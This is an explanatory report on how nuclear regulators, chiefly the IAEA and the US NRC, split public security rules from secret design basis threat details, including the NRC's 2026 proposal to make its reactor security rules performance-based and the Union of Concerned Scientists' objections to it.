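# Public security rules and secret threat details in nuclear regulation, and what the same split would mean for frontier AI

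## What do nuclear regulators publish about security, and what do they keep secret?

Nuclear security means preventing the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of sites that hold it. Governments regulate it through laws, licences and inspections, much as they regulate other hazards, but they keep some of the rules secret. The public requirements are the laws, regulations and guidance that set out what the operators of reactors, fuel plants and storage sites must do. The restricted details, which go only to approved people who need them, cover the attackers a site must be able to defeat, the weaknesses of particular sites and the arrangements that protect each one. Governments that want security rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, would have to separate public requirements from restricted details in a similar way.

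The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes recommendations on protecting nuclear sites. One of them, restated in the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2016), is that the computers used for a site's guarding, safety and material accounting should withstand attack to a standard "consistent with the threat assessment or design basis threat". Anyone can therefore learn that the computers need protection, but how capable an attacker they must withstand depends on the design basis threat, and each state withholds the details of its own. The public can see only a blank form for one, in the appendix to the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a free 2021 guide with the series number 10-G (Rev. 1). The form has one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed, with the words "Insert a number" where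 the size of the group would go.

### The basic terms

Physical protection means the guards, barriers, detection and procedures that prevent theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear sites. To decide how much protection a site needs, a state first carries out a threat assessment, which analyzes who might attack or steal, and with what intentions and capabilities. The state uses this assessment to write a design basis threat (DBT), which describes the adversaries that the site's protection has to defeat. The DBT limits what the site must defend against, even though stronger adversaries exist.

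For less dangerous material, a state may instead write a representative threat statement, which usually describes adversaries in less detail and isn't fitted to a particular site. The choice between the two is tied to the kind of rule the regulator uses. A performance-based rule sets the required result and lets the operator decide how to achieve it, so the operator has to know the threat. A prescriptive rule sets the measures, such as a minimum number of guards, and an operator can comply without knowing whom the guards are there to stop. According to the IAEA, a regulator taking the prescriptive approach uses the threat statement to set the measures "without sharing threat information with the operators". Fewer people therefore need to know the secret details under prescriptive rules.

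The IAEA advises states to consider a design basis threat (DBT) for theft of the most sensitive category of nuclear material and for sabotage that could have severe radiological consequences. It also suggests a DBT for lesser targets if the state knows of an adversary who intends to attack or has too little intelligence to rule one out.

### From the treaty to the site plan

The documents that govern a nuclear site's security range from a treaty that anyone can read online to a plan that only a few people are allowed to read.

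| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments, by negotiation | Anyone |
| International guidance | IAEA staff and experts from member states | Anyone |
| National laws and regulations | Legislatures and regulators | Anyone, where the state publishes them |
| Public guidance on compliance | Regulators | Anyone |
| Restricted guidance | Regulators | Operators, contractors and officials who need it |
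| DBT specifics | An authority the state appoints, with intelligence services, police and others | Regulators, the operators who must meet the DBT, and officials who need it |
| Site security plan | The operator | The operator's security staff and the regulator |

The top-level document is the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, which was called the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material until governments amended it in 2005. It requires each party to protect civilian nuclear material against theft and civilian sites against sabotage, and to set up a regulator with the power to inspect and enforce. One of its principles is that protection should be based on the state's current evaluation of the threat, but the treaty does not describe that threat.

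The IAEA publishes more detailed guidance, mainly in its *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/225. All member states get 120 days to comment on a draft in this series before a committee approves it. The guidance is not binding by itself, but it acquires legal force through other documents. Sarah Case Lackner (2025) noted in NTI's *Recommendations for the Ongoing Revision of IAEA NSS No. 13* that INFCIRC/225 appears in agreements between states and in some national regulations. Under a United States export rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Physical security standards*, American officials look for written assurances of protection at least comparable to INFCIRC/225 before they accept a recipient country's security as adequate.

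National practice varies more than the table suggests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and other security risks, proposed in *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) that the IAEA encourage states to publish their nuclear security regulations, which suggests that not all of them do. A single subject can also be partly public and partly secret. The United States, for instance, publishes an outline of its DBT as a regulation but withholds the specifics.

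The site security plan comes last because it covers only one site. A design basis threat (DBT) may apply to a whole class of sites, and every operator in the class needs it. The plan sets out how one operator intends to defeat that threat with its own fences, guards and procedures, so other operators don't routinely need to read it.

### How a state writes a design basis threat

The DBT entered the IAEA's recommendations in 1999, and a first guide to writing one followed in 2009. By 2016 the IAEA had concluded that this guide said too little about cyber-attack, since it did little more than list "cyber skills" among an adversary's possible traits. Member states also found it unclear about what they could use instead of a DBT. The IAEA planned a replacement for late 2018 and published it in May 2021. The newer guide has five steps.

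A state first decides which authority leads the threat assessment and which, possibly a different one, writes the DBT. The IAEA expects intelligence services, police, armed forces, the interior and foreign ministries, computer security centres and the nuclear regulator to have relevant expertise. Operators can also report threats specific to their sites and, if the regulator asks, explain what a tougher DBT would cost them. The authority that the state has put in charge makes the final decision on the DBT's contents.

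The second step is the threat assessment. Officials gather intelligence, police and customs information, operators' incident reports, open sources and evidence of attacks on other critical infrastructure. They then judge how credible each item is, considering the source's honesty and technical competence. The IAEA lists 20 attributes to consider for every adversary, from motivation and funding to numbers, weapons, computer skills and help from insiders. The resulting assessment describes adversaries and their capabilities, not attack scenarios. The IAEA also warns that defences built only against known threats may fail against future ones, so officials should include credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

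In the third step, officials turn the assessment into a DBT. They first remove adversaries who could not cause unacceptable radiological consequences and, more cautiously, those who seem to have no wish to. They may not remove an adversary just because a site's present defences would stop it, since the operator could later take those defences away if nothing in the DBT called for them. Officials record why they left anyone out, and reconsider if new information undermines the reason. They sort the remaining adversaries into types, each of which must be a credible combination of traits rather than a collection of the worst features of every group on the list. They then adjust the types for policy, fit them to particular sites or transports, and consult the other authorities and affected parties before settling the text.

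Because of the policy adjustment, the DBT reflects officials' judgments as well as intelligence. Officials may raise the assumed capabilities of attackers to allow for uncertainty, or to keep the confidence of the public and neighbouring states. They may lower them because the protection would cost more than the benefit justifies. The state also sets a threshold above which it, not the operator, bears the main responsibility for stopping an attack. A DBT therefore records a decision about how much security operators must pay for and what the state will take on itself. In most areas of regulation the public could read and dispute such a decision, but here it is kept in a protected document with the intelligence.

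The fourth step is to use the DBT. Under a performance-based approach, the regulator sends it to the operators. Each operator works out credible attack scenarios with the regulator, designs defences against them and describes those defences in its site security plan. The site may operate once the regulator has evaluated and approved the plan. A state can combine this approach with prescriptive rules, for example by using the performance-based approach only for the sites where an attack would do the most harm.

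The last step is regular review, which the IAEA suggests every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after a serious event anywhere, a change in the law or a change at a site. A review does not have to lead to a revision. Because some information is too urgent to wait for a review, the IAEA also wants authorities to have a separate channel for warning operators quickly, and it suggests alert levels with extra measures agreed in advance.

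The guide describes this whole procedure publicly, but the IAEA wants states to treat as sensitive information any design basis threat or representative threat statement that designers and evaluators use. Information is sensitive if its disclosure, alteration or loss could compromise nuclear security. States typically protect the written threat assessment and the details of intelligence sources in the same way. Agencies that pool threat information need a secure way to share it, and sometimes a written agreement, before they begin.

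### Why the details stay with each state

One legal reason is that, under the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, responsibility for a state's physical protection regime "rests entirely with that State". The IAEA gives advice but does not set the threat that a French or Indian site must defeat. NTI would like IAEA guides to name a minimum threat that the most sensitive sites everywhere should withstand, including a well-placed insider and "a modest group of well-trained, well-armed outsiders". Even this proposal does not specify the size of the group.

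States also keep threat details secret to protect intelligence sources. The state's own agencies hold much of the information behind a DBT, and a precise description of an adversary can reveal who supplied the information. Under Article 6 of the treaty, a state that receives information in confidence from another party must protect it and may pass it on only with that party's consent. The treaty also does not require a state to provide information that its national law forbids it to communicate, or that would endanger its own security or the physical protection of nuclear material and sites. Under a separate principle, states should set domestic confidentiality rules for information whose disclosure could compromise physical protection.

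The treaty requires more of states in an emergency. After a theft, a state must take steps to inform other states that appear to be concerned. A state that learns of a credible sabotage threat in another country must decide how to warn that country as soon as possible. States "may" consult one another about ordinary improvements to protection at home.

The IAEA's draft guide *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025) says a thief who stole a security plan would learn about the barriers, the guards, the size of the response force and its likely arrival time. A published design basis threat (DBT) would tell an attacker what strength the defence had planned for and, by implication, what might exceed it. The case for secrecy is weaker for anything an attacker could learn by watching the site from the road.

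### Classified information and protected information

Nuclear security information can be legally secret in two ways. Some is classified as part of a government's national security system, and generally only people whom the government has vetted and authorised, known as cleared people, may see it. Other information is unclassified, but the law still restricts who may have it. The United States calls its version of this second category for nuclear sites Safeguards Information. The second category suits the nuclear industry because private companies, guard contractors and equipment suppliers all handle security details every day.

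The IAEA reasons similarly in its draft that national secrecy rules tend to be general and designed for government papers, so a state may prefer a nuclear-specific scheme that covers both public bodies and companies. Under either approach, access should depend on need to know, so that people see only what their jobs require. Even unclassified information in this field may be withheld from the public. The draft also calls for penalties for breaches, which could include fines, suspension of a licence and criminal charges.

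The category of protected information can become broad. The IAEA's examples include details of the design basis threat (DBT), site arrangements, and a weakness in a minor system if it points to the same weakness in a more important one. An operator may see no value in a technical detail that an attacker would find very useful, and the IAEA advises protecting information according to the worst consequence of losing it. The same draft asks states to consider other aims, including transparency, but doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

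Because the details are withheld, people without approved access cannot judge whether a DBT is demanding enough or whether a site meets it. Secrecy also limits learning, since an operator or state that discovers a weakness cannot freely tell others who may have the same one. NTI has made proposals relevant to both problems. It wants regulators to include judgements of security performance in their annual reports, and it calls for public reviews of significant incidents that leave out sensitive and site-specific facts. It also wants states to exchange threat information that is not sensitive and to make more use of peer review, in which foreign experts examine a country's arrangements at its invitation. By NTI's count, only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities had requested the IAEA's physical protection review in the previous five years.

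## How does the United States divide its nuclear security rules?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear sites, publishes its outline of the design basis threat (DBT) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal agencies' rules. The outline is in title 10, part 73, under *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, so lawyers cite it as 10 CFR 73.1. In 2026, the NRC proposed rewriting part 73.

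### What the public regulation contains

10 CFR 73.1 sets out two design basis threats (DBTs). The first is for radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a plant or shipment that could endanger the public through radiation. It generally applies to power reactors and to the fuel plants that handle the most sensitive material. The second applies only to those fuel plants and is for theft or diversion of plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium above a certain amount. *§ 73.2 Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations sets that amount at 5,000 grams and counts each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 as 2.5 grams, so two kilograms of plutonium are enough to reach it.

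The two lists of adversary attributes are almost identical. Operators must prepare for well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and who know which equipment to look for. The attackers may come as one group, several groups, individuals or a mixture. They may have help from an insider, who might only pass on information or might join the attack. The lists also include automatic weapons, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for land and water. Separate entries cover an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber-attack.

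The regulation does not give the number of attackers or insiders, the size of any bomb, or the full range of weapons. Its entire entry on computers is "A cyber attack". *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the explanation that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published with the current text, defines this as an ability to alter or destroy data, block access to systems and stop the equipment they control, but does not state how skilled the attacker would be. An operator with only the public text would know what kinds of attack to plan for, but not how many guards to hire.

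### Adversary characteristics documents

The missing details are in two adversary characteristics documents, one for sabotage and one for theft. A technical basis document explains the reasons for them, which come largely from intelligence. Two regulatory guides, 5.69 for sabotage and 5.70 for theft, explain how to apply the threat at a site. When the NRC issued the 2007 rule, it printed a table showing where the public could find related documents, and all five of these are marked "no" in every column.

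According to the NRC, reactors and fuel plants have the same legal requirements, but the closed documents differ on how each kind of site should meet them, and those differences are classified. Someone who compared the two public lists might therefore conclude that both kinds of site face the same threat.

The NRC treats the adversary characteristics documents as guidance and maintains that the public rule contains every legally binding requirement. It can therefore revise the specifics after a periodic threat review without amending 10 CFR 73.1, provided the new details fit the rule's existing wording. Operators still have reason to follow the guidance, because the NRC must approve their security plans and tests their guards in force-on-force exercises against a threat consistent with the DBT.

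The NRC accepts, citing a 1987 court decision, that it may not consider economic factors when it decides what level of protection is adequate, and it denied having considered them when it wrote 10 CFR 73.1. But it acknowledged that it may consider the relative costs of different methods in its implementation decisions, which are in the closed documents. The public therefore cannot read the documents in which cost may have been a factor.

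### Safeguards Information

Much of this material is Safeguards Information (SGI), which is unclassified but legally protected. Congress created the legal basis for SGI in 1980, in a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC may restrict information only if its release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. It must also apply "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect the public.

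Congress added other limits. The NRC may not use the category to keep information from authorised congressional committees, or to forbid disclosure of the routes and quantities of certain nuclear shipments. Courts may review its decisions about what falls within the category. The NRC must also justify each new SGI regulation or order to Congress, and until 2000 it had to report every quarter on how it had applied them.

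Three sections of 10 CFR part 73 put the law into practice, and their present form dates from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008). Section 73.21 sets out the general duties. It allows the NRC to impose extra protection requirements on anyone who acquires Safeguards Information (SGI), while the NRC presumes that police agencies' own procedures are good enough (FindLaw, *§ 10.73.21 Protection of Safeguards Information*).

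The list of what counts as SGI for the more sensitive sites is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.22 Protection of Safeguards Information*. It includes:

- the site's security plan, and the size, weapons and arrival times of its response forces
- alarm layouts and drawings of the security system that members of the public could not easily work out for themselves
- the adversary characteristics document and guidance on applying the DBT
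- the parts of inspection reports that reveal weaknesses nobody has yet corrected.

Most SGI has no fixed date for becoming public. A document remains SGI until its contents no longer meet the criteria, though the schedules of certain shipments stop being SGI ten days after the last shipment in a series. Even after an operator has fixed a weakness, officials must consider whether publishing it would harm other sites with similar systems.

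Security information about less dangerous nuclear material falls under a lighter version of the SGI rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.23 Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling*. The conditions for access are the same, but the storage rules are looser. Full SGI must be kept in a locked security container and on computers isolated from any network that unauthorised people can use. Information in the lighter tier can be kept in a locked filing cabinet and on an ordinary company computer with a password. The lighter tier's list of protected items omits the adversary characteristics documents. Research reactors, which can fall into this tier, do not have to defend against the DBT.

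To see SGI, a person normally needs an FBI criminal records check, a background check showing that they are trustworthy and reliable, and a need to know. Whoever is responsible for protecting the information decides whether the person's work requires it. That work can be a private job, such as designing fences for a reactor operator, but being curious or living near the plant does not establish a need to know. In a licensing hearing, a person has a need to know if the information is necessary to argue a specific point and they have the skill or training to use it. The presiding officer settles disputes.

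The penalties apply to anyone who breaks the SGI regulations, including people and companies without a nuclear licence. The U.S. Code sets a maximum civil penalty of $100,000 per violation and counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum is now $372,240 per violation per day, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Wilfully breaking the regulations is also a crime under the U.S. Code.

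Both SGI and classified information are shared on a need-to-know basis, but they differ mainly in who can qualify. For classified information, the Code of Federal Regulations defines need to know in terms of lawful and authorised government work, and the reader generally needs a security clearance. The SGI definition includes contractual work and employment by a licence holder, so an operator can brief its guards and suppliers without getting each of them a clearance. Operators can also receive some classified information under separate rules, but the NRC may not forward them anything marked Top Secret. They may therefore have to defend against a threat without seeing the most sensitive intelligence behind it.

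### How the split developed

The DBTs have been in the public regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The older text gave only a rough sense of how many attackers to expect, describing the saboteurs as "several persons" and the thieves as "a small group".

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC reviewed the DBTs and decided to strengthen them. It consulted federal, state and local agencies and the nuclear industry, then issued orders on April 29, 2003 that bound existing operators directly. The existence of the orders was public, and the government's official journal published a notice of the reactor order a week later. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) records that operators rewrote their security plans in response and that the NRC had finished approving them by October 29, 2004.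 The public learned of general measures such as extra patrols and more guard posts, but the specifics were SGI.

For the next few years the public regulation was out of date because the orders required more. In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizens' group, petitioned the NRC to rewrite it. The group asked for a DBT that exceeded the capabilities shown in the 2001 attacks by a margin of safety, and for steel shields to protect reactors from aircraft. In August 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise the DBTs by rulemaking and to consider twelve factors. The NRC published a proposal that November and the final rule in March 2007.

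The law required the NRC to consider the factors but did not require it to include any of them in the text. The agency's explanation of the final rule shows that several appear only in part.

| Factor listed by Congress | What the NRC did |
|---|---|
| The September 11 attacks | Added several modes of attack and attackers willing to kill or be killed |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added cyber-attack; kept incapacitating agents |
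| Several coordinated teams with many members | Added multiple groups; gave no number |
| Help from several employees | Removed wording that implied a single insider; gave no number |
| Suicide attacks | Added willingness to be killed |
| Attacks by water and air | Added attacks by water; left out attacks by air |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Removed an upper limit from the wording on weapons; added waterborne bombs |
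| Attackers with expert knowledge of the site | Added knowledge of which equipment to target |
| Long-lasting fires | Treated fire as a result of attack, and dealt with it in separate orders |
| Attacks on spent fuel shipments | Dealt with in a separate order, with a further rule planned |
| Emergency planning | Dealt with outside the rule |
| Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft or diversion |

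The NRC received 919 comments on the proposal. About 820 of them favoured aircraft shields or something similar, but the NRC rejected the shields. Cyber-attack was the only new element it added to the DBT because of the comments.

Comments also improved the wording. The proposal had described attackers "capable of operating as one or more teams". Several people pointed out that an operator could read "or" as permission to prepare for only one team. The NRC did not concede that the phrase was ambiguous, but it replaced it with a list of attack modes and made clear that a site must be ready for each. Outsiders could find this problem because the wording was public, but they could not check the number of attackers, which was not in the public text.

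### Why the NRC left out the specifics

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal, *Design Basis Threat* (2005), contains the fullest statement of the agency's reasoning. The NRC argued that details such as weapons, force size, ammunition, vehicles and bomb sizes "could substantially assist an adversary in planning an attack". It also accepted that the public has "a vital stake in the security of these facilities" and a right to comment meaningfully on changes to the regulations. The published outline was its compromise between secrecy and public comment. The NRC did not explain how it had weighed the two, or why this level of detail was right.

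The NRC described how it arrived at the number of attackers. Analysts examined the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including the rare very large ones, and looked for changes in the long-term trend. They also studied attacks on protected sites and terrorist training manuals. An outsider can judge whether this method is sensible, but can't check whether the NRC applied it well or see the resulting number.

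Some commenters wanted the number of attackers to be comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11. The NRC answered that the government's terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, although the FBI counted them as one act by four teams. Others asked for protection against groups of up to two dozen. The NRC replied that it partly agreed, pointed to its new wording on modes of attack, and took no further action. None of these commenters could find out whether the number already in the closed documents was higher or lower than the one they proposed.

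The 2007 text is also less clear about the scale of an attack than the text it replaced. The NRC removed "several persons" and "small group" because it considered them subjective, and it changed weapons "up to and including" a certain type to weapons "including" that type. It described the new wording on groups as more specific, which is true of tactics, but it also said the changes gave it more flexibility in defining the adversary. The old phrases loosely limited what the closed documents could contain, and the new text has no equivalent. The NRC can now raise the assumed number of attackers considerably, or lower it, without proposing a new rule.

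Citizens' groups called this secret rulemaking, and the dispute later went to court. They objected in particular that, during the comment period, the NRC had shown the draft adversary characteristics documents and guides to operators, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, and the states of New Jersey and Illinois. The NRC responded that these readers had the necessary clearance and a need to know, and that it had received no non-public comments on the rule. It also argued that nobody needed the closed documents to comment, since members of the public had commented on numbers, explosives and weapons without them.

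The industry's own objection was that the NRC could make expensive changes to the details without proper consultation. It wanted the rule to formally incorporate the closed documents. The NRC refused because incorporating them would have been inconsistent with treating them as guidance and could have exposed them to public disclosure. But it agreed to produce a documented evaluation whenever a change in the threat led it to revise them.

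### Regulatory Guide 5.69

The clearest case of the split is the guide that explains how to apply the sabotage DBT at a reactor. The NRC first issued it in 2007 and announced a revision in March 2022 in a public notice, *Guidance for the Application of Radiological Sabotage Design-Basis Threat* (2022). The guide is SGI, but the notice gives the guide's title and purpose, the reasons for revising it, and two officials to contact for access.

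The consultation was also closed to the public. On December 23, 2015, the NRC emailed a draft to cleared stakeholders with a need to know, and it accepted their comments until March 7, 2016. It received "several" comments, which contain SGI, as do the agency's replies. The NRC's commissioners approved edits to the guide in November 2021 in a memorandum that is also not public. In the notice, the NRC does not explain why nearly six years passed between the end of the comment period and publication.

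According to the public notice, inspections, exercises and enforcement had revealed places where the 2007 guide was unclear or lacked technical information. The revision also changed the adversary characteristics to match security requirements introduced since 2007, but the notice does not indicate whether the assumed adversary became stronger or weaker.

Operators do not have to follow the guide, but the NRC classes it as a rule for the purposes of the Congressional Review Act, under which agencies report new rules to Congress. The NRC described the adversary characteristics documents as guidance in 2007, but the notice cites a March 2006 order titled "Order Requiring Compliance with Updated Adversary Characteristic".

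### One phrase, from the regulation to the site plan

The public regulation, 10 CFR 73.1, lists "a land vehicle bomb assault" as a kind of threat but does not specify its size. Until 2007, the regulation referred to a bomb in a four-wheel drive vehicle. The NRC then deleted "four-wheel drive", which widened the range of vehicles, and added that attackers might combine the bomb with another assault.

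The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.55 Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities* is also public. It requires a reactor operator to build vehicle barriers at a distance "adequate" to protect the people and equipment that prevent severe damage to the fuel. This is a performance-based rule, because the operator must work out what distance is adequate. A few prescriptive rules accompany it, such as the requirement that movable barriers have backup power or some other way to close if the electricity fails.

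Calculating an adequate distance requires knowing how powerful the bomb is. The adversary characteristics document gives this type of detail, along with the vehicles to consider. Regulatory Guide 5.69 describes a method, acceptable to NRC staff, for using the threat to design a site's protection.

The operator applies all this to its own site. It identifies the equipment that must survive, examines local conditions and works out where the barriers need to go. It must keep these analyses and protect them as SGI. The site security plan, which the NRC reviews and approves, describes the barriers and what each one is for. Written procedures under the plan assign duties to particular posts. The operator does not need approval for these procedures, but NRC inspectors may examine them.

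At this point a general phrase has become a barrier in a specific place that may well be visible from a public road. Someone could measure its distance from the nearest building but could not tell whether that distance was adequate, because they would not know the size of the bomb or which equipment the operator was protecting.

### What an outsider can infer

An outsider can be fairly sure which kinds of attack a reactor must be ready for, and which kinds are excluded in some cases. The NRC set the DBT at the largest adversary that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. It excluded attack from the air because active defence would require military weapons, and it considered a DBT unreasonable if private guards could meet it only with weapons they are not allowed to have. It still ordered operators to prepare to limit the damage from an aircraft strike. Below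 the DBT limit, it declined to draw a fixed line between the operator's responsibility and the government's.

The public text can also reveal something about earlier secret decisions. The NRC said that the 2007 rule reflected requirements already in force and that existing operators would not have to change their approved plans. The differences between the old and new wording therefore roughly show what the 2003 orders had added, such as waterborne bombs and more varied modes of attack. The public first learned this from the November 2005 proposal, about two and a half years after the orders, and the proposal gave no quantities.

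The threat details can change while the public text stays the same. The adversary attributes in 10 CFR 73.1 still read as the NRC wrote them in 2007, but the NRC revised the characteristics behind them in the 2022 guide. It chose to publish a notice of the revision. Without that notice, an outsider reading the regulation would have had no sign of the change.

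## How much can a public security rule say?

A performance-based rule gives outsiders little to check if a secret document defines the required result. The public outline of the American design basis threat (DBT), for example, contains no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding it is to require operators to defeat the DBT. A prescriptive rule gives them more to check, because anyone can read and argue about a required fence or number of guards.

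The current rule for power reactors, 10 CFR 73.55, combines the two. Operators must protect against the DBT, but they must also have at least ten armed responders and light parts of the site to 0.2 foot-candles, several times brighter than a full moon. Because these numbers are public, someone who thinks ten responders are too few can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or Congress to require more, and a guard at a site with only eight can tell that the site is breaking the rule.

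The rule requires every site to have at least ten responders, but the actual size of each site's force is Safeguards Information (SGI). Ten responders might easily stop a small group of attackers but lose to a large one, and the assumed size of the group is secret. Outsiders can therefore learn from the prescriptive part of the rule what every site must have, but not whether it is enough.

Performance-based rules avoid some of the problems with lists of required measures. A site can have everything on a regulator's list and still be badly defended, because the measures don't work well together or don't suit the site. Lists also go out of date. A minimum light level makes sense if a guard watches the fence with the naked eye, but less sense if the site uses thermal cameras. A number of guards that suits a large plant from the 1970s may be wrong for a small reactor with its vital equipment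 underground.

Operators must know the threat to comply with performance-based rules, so switching to such rules leaves the public with less to read and requires more people in the industry to see the secret threat details.

### The NRC's 2026 proposal

In *Modernizing Security Requirements*, published on June 26, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing many of its prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones. President Trump had directed the agency in May 2025, through Executive Order 14300, to revise its reactor security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The trade magazine Nuclear News called the 253-page document an "omnibus" overhaul in *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026), because it also covers subjects such as drug testing and spent fuel storage.

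The agency had started moving this way before the order. The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024) offered developers of new designs performance-based alternatives. The 2026 proposal would also give operators of existing reactors more freedom.

| Subject | Current public rule | Proposed public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the site's strategy needs |
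| Lighting | At least 0.2 foot-candles | No fixed level; the operator must be able to detect and assess threats at all times |
| Clear ground beside barriers | Required | Not required; the operator must still detect intruders |
| On-the-job training for guards | 40 hours | The operator decides |
| Security programme reviews | At least every 24 months | Timing depends on risk |
| Tactical response drills | Four a year | Two a year |
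| Each guard's part in a force-on-force exercise | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Required confidence in the defence | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| What the defence must prevent | Significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage | A radiation release above a set dose |

Some of these changes would hide more from the public than others. The drills would become less frequent, but anyone could still read and criticise the new frequency. The rule would no longer state a minimum number of responders, and no public figure would replace it.

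The NRC would keep many of the deleted details, such as its criteria for barriers and access control, as voluntary guidance. Outsiders could still learn from any public guidance what the agency considers acceptable, but they could no longer assume that a site follows that guidance.

Existing operators could keep their present arrangements, since a site that complies with the current rule would also comply with the new one. If they chose to change them, the NRC would verify the results through inspections. In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to have inspectors look at overall performance instead of a list of separate requirements, which the NRC says would take about half the previous resources. The commissioners also decided to phase out NRC-led force-on-force drills by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

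### The NRC's reasons

When the NRC (2026) announced the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The agency's explanation for the lighting change fits this description. It argued that modern surveillance systems detect people at longer range and more reliably than a human observer can at 0.2 foot-candles, so a fixed light level no longer serves much purpose. It similarly argued that some sites don't need clear ground beside barriers because of their layout or equipment.

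The agency's explanation for the ten responders was much shorter. It said operators should have the flexibility to decide how many responders they need to carry out their own strategy and respond to the DBT. It did not argue that ten was too many or that publishing the number helped attackers.

The proposal would also let operators rely partly or entirely on police or other armed responders from outside the site. Operators would need the Commission's approval before relying on them entirely. The NRC expects the proposal's alternatives to suit mostly new types of reactor with security built into the design, although current operators could also use the one on outside responders.

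The NRC maintains that changing "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance" would not lower the standard, although the new phrase sounds weaker. In 2016, while considering the force-on-force programme, the Commission decided that the two phrases were functionally equivalent and that security rules should not demand "zero risk". The proposal would make the text match that decision. Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, so an outsider could not have used the old one to show that a site's defences were too weak. The new wording could still matter in a dispute over how much protection the NRC may require.

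The NRC estimates that the whole package would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. That is about $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for industry, or roughly half a million dollars a year for each of the country's 90-odd reactors. But the estimate includes the changes to drug testing, spent fuel storage and other matters, so it doesn't show how much operators would save by employing fewer guards.

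Part of the proposal would tighten security requirements for moderately sensitive nuclear material. The NRC's basic requirements for this category, which can include the high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) that many new reactor designs need, date from 1979. Studies after the September 11 attacks revealed risks that the old rules did not address. The NRC responded with orders for sites holding more sensitive or less sensitive material, but it never wrote a full set of measures for this middle category, because only research and test reactors held it at the time. The new requirements would be largely performance-based, which shows that performance-based rules need not be weaker than the prescriptive rules they replace.

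### Defining sabotage by dose

The most complicated change concerns what a reactor's defences must prevent. Operators currently have to stop attackers from causing significant damage to the reactor core or sabotaging spent fuel. The NRC would instead require them to prevent a release of radioactive material that causes doses above certain limits. The agency says this would work better for new reactors, some of which have no conventional core.

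The limits are already public because the NRC uses them to evaluate reactor designs. The main one, in 10 CFR 50.34, is a radiation dose of 25 rem to a person at the edge of the site's exclusion area over any two-hour period after a release begins. A second limit, also 25 rem, applies farther away and covers the entire release.

Operators that adopted the new objective would have to look for "achievable target sets". A target set is a combination of equipment and staff actions whose loss could lead to a serious release. It counts as achievable if it meets three conditions:

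- The DBT adversary is capable of destroying or disabling it.
- Staff could not repair or offset the damage before the release exceeded the dose limits.
- Its loss would irreversibly lead to a dose above those limits.

The result would determine how much of 10 CFR 73.55 applied. If an operator found no achievable target sets, even without relying on guards, detection systems or action by its staff, it would be exempt from the rest of that section, including the requirement for armed response. It would still have to follow other rules, such as those on protecting SGI and computers. An operator that found none only because it relied on such measures would have to ensure that they would work when needed, but could limit its security programme accordingly. An operator that found achievable target sets would have to implement the whole section.

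Anyone can read the dose limits and the three conditions. But the first condition depends on the adversary's capabilities, which are secret, so a neighbour could not check an operator's conclusion that no achievable target sets exist. A site could be exempt from most of the public security rule because of an analysis the public cannot review.

The operator of a spent fuel store outside an operating reactor's protected area could also choose existing rules for stored fuel, which do not require protection against the DBT. Operators can already seek case-by-case exemptions from the reactor rules. The NRC argues that fuel in robust dry casks, with no reactor alongside, poses a much smaller risk.

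### The Union of Concerned Scientists' objections

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a science advocacy group, objected on the day the NRC announced the proposal. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, UCS's director of nuclear power safety, said the aim was "simply to save reactor owners money" by letting them cut security staff and programmes. He also criticised the NRC for eliminating its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which it set up after the September 11 attacks.

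Lyman's main objection was that security forces would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Published dose figures support him. The NRC has estimated that the highest dose anyone could have received at the edge of that site was less than 0.1 rem, although about half the core melted. A release could therefore be far larger than the one at Three Mile Island and remain below the 25 rem limit. In a footnote to the limit, the NRC cautions that 25 rem is a reference value for evaluating designs, not an acceptable emergency dose for the public.

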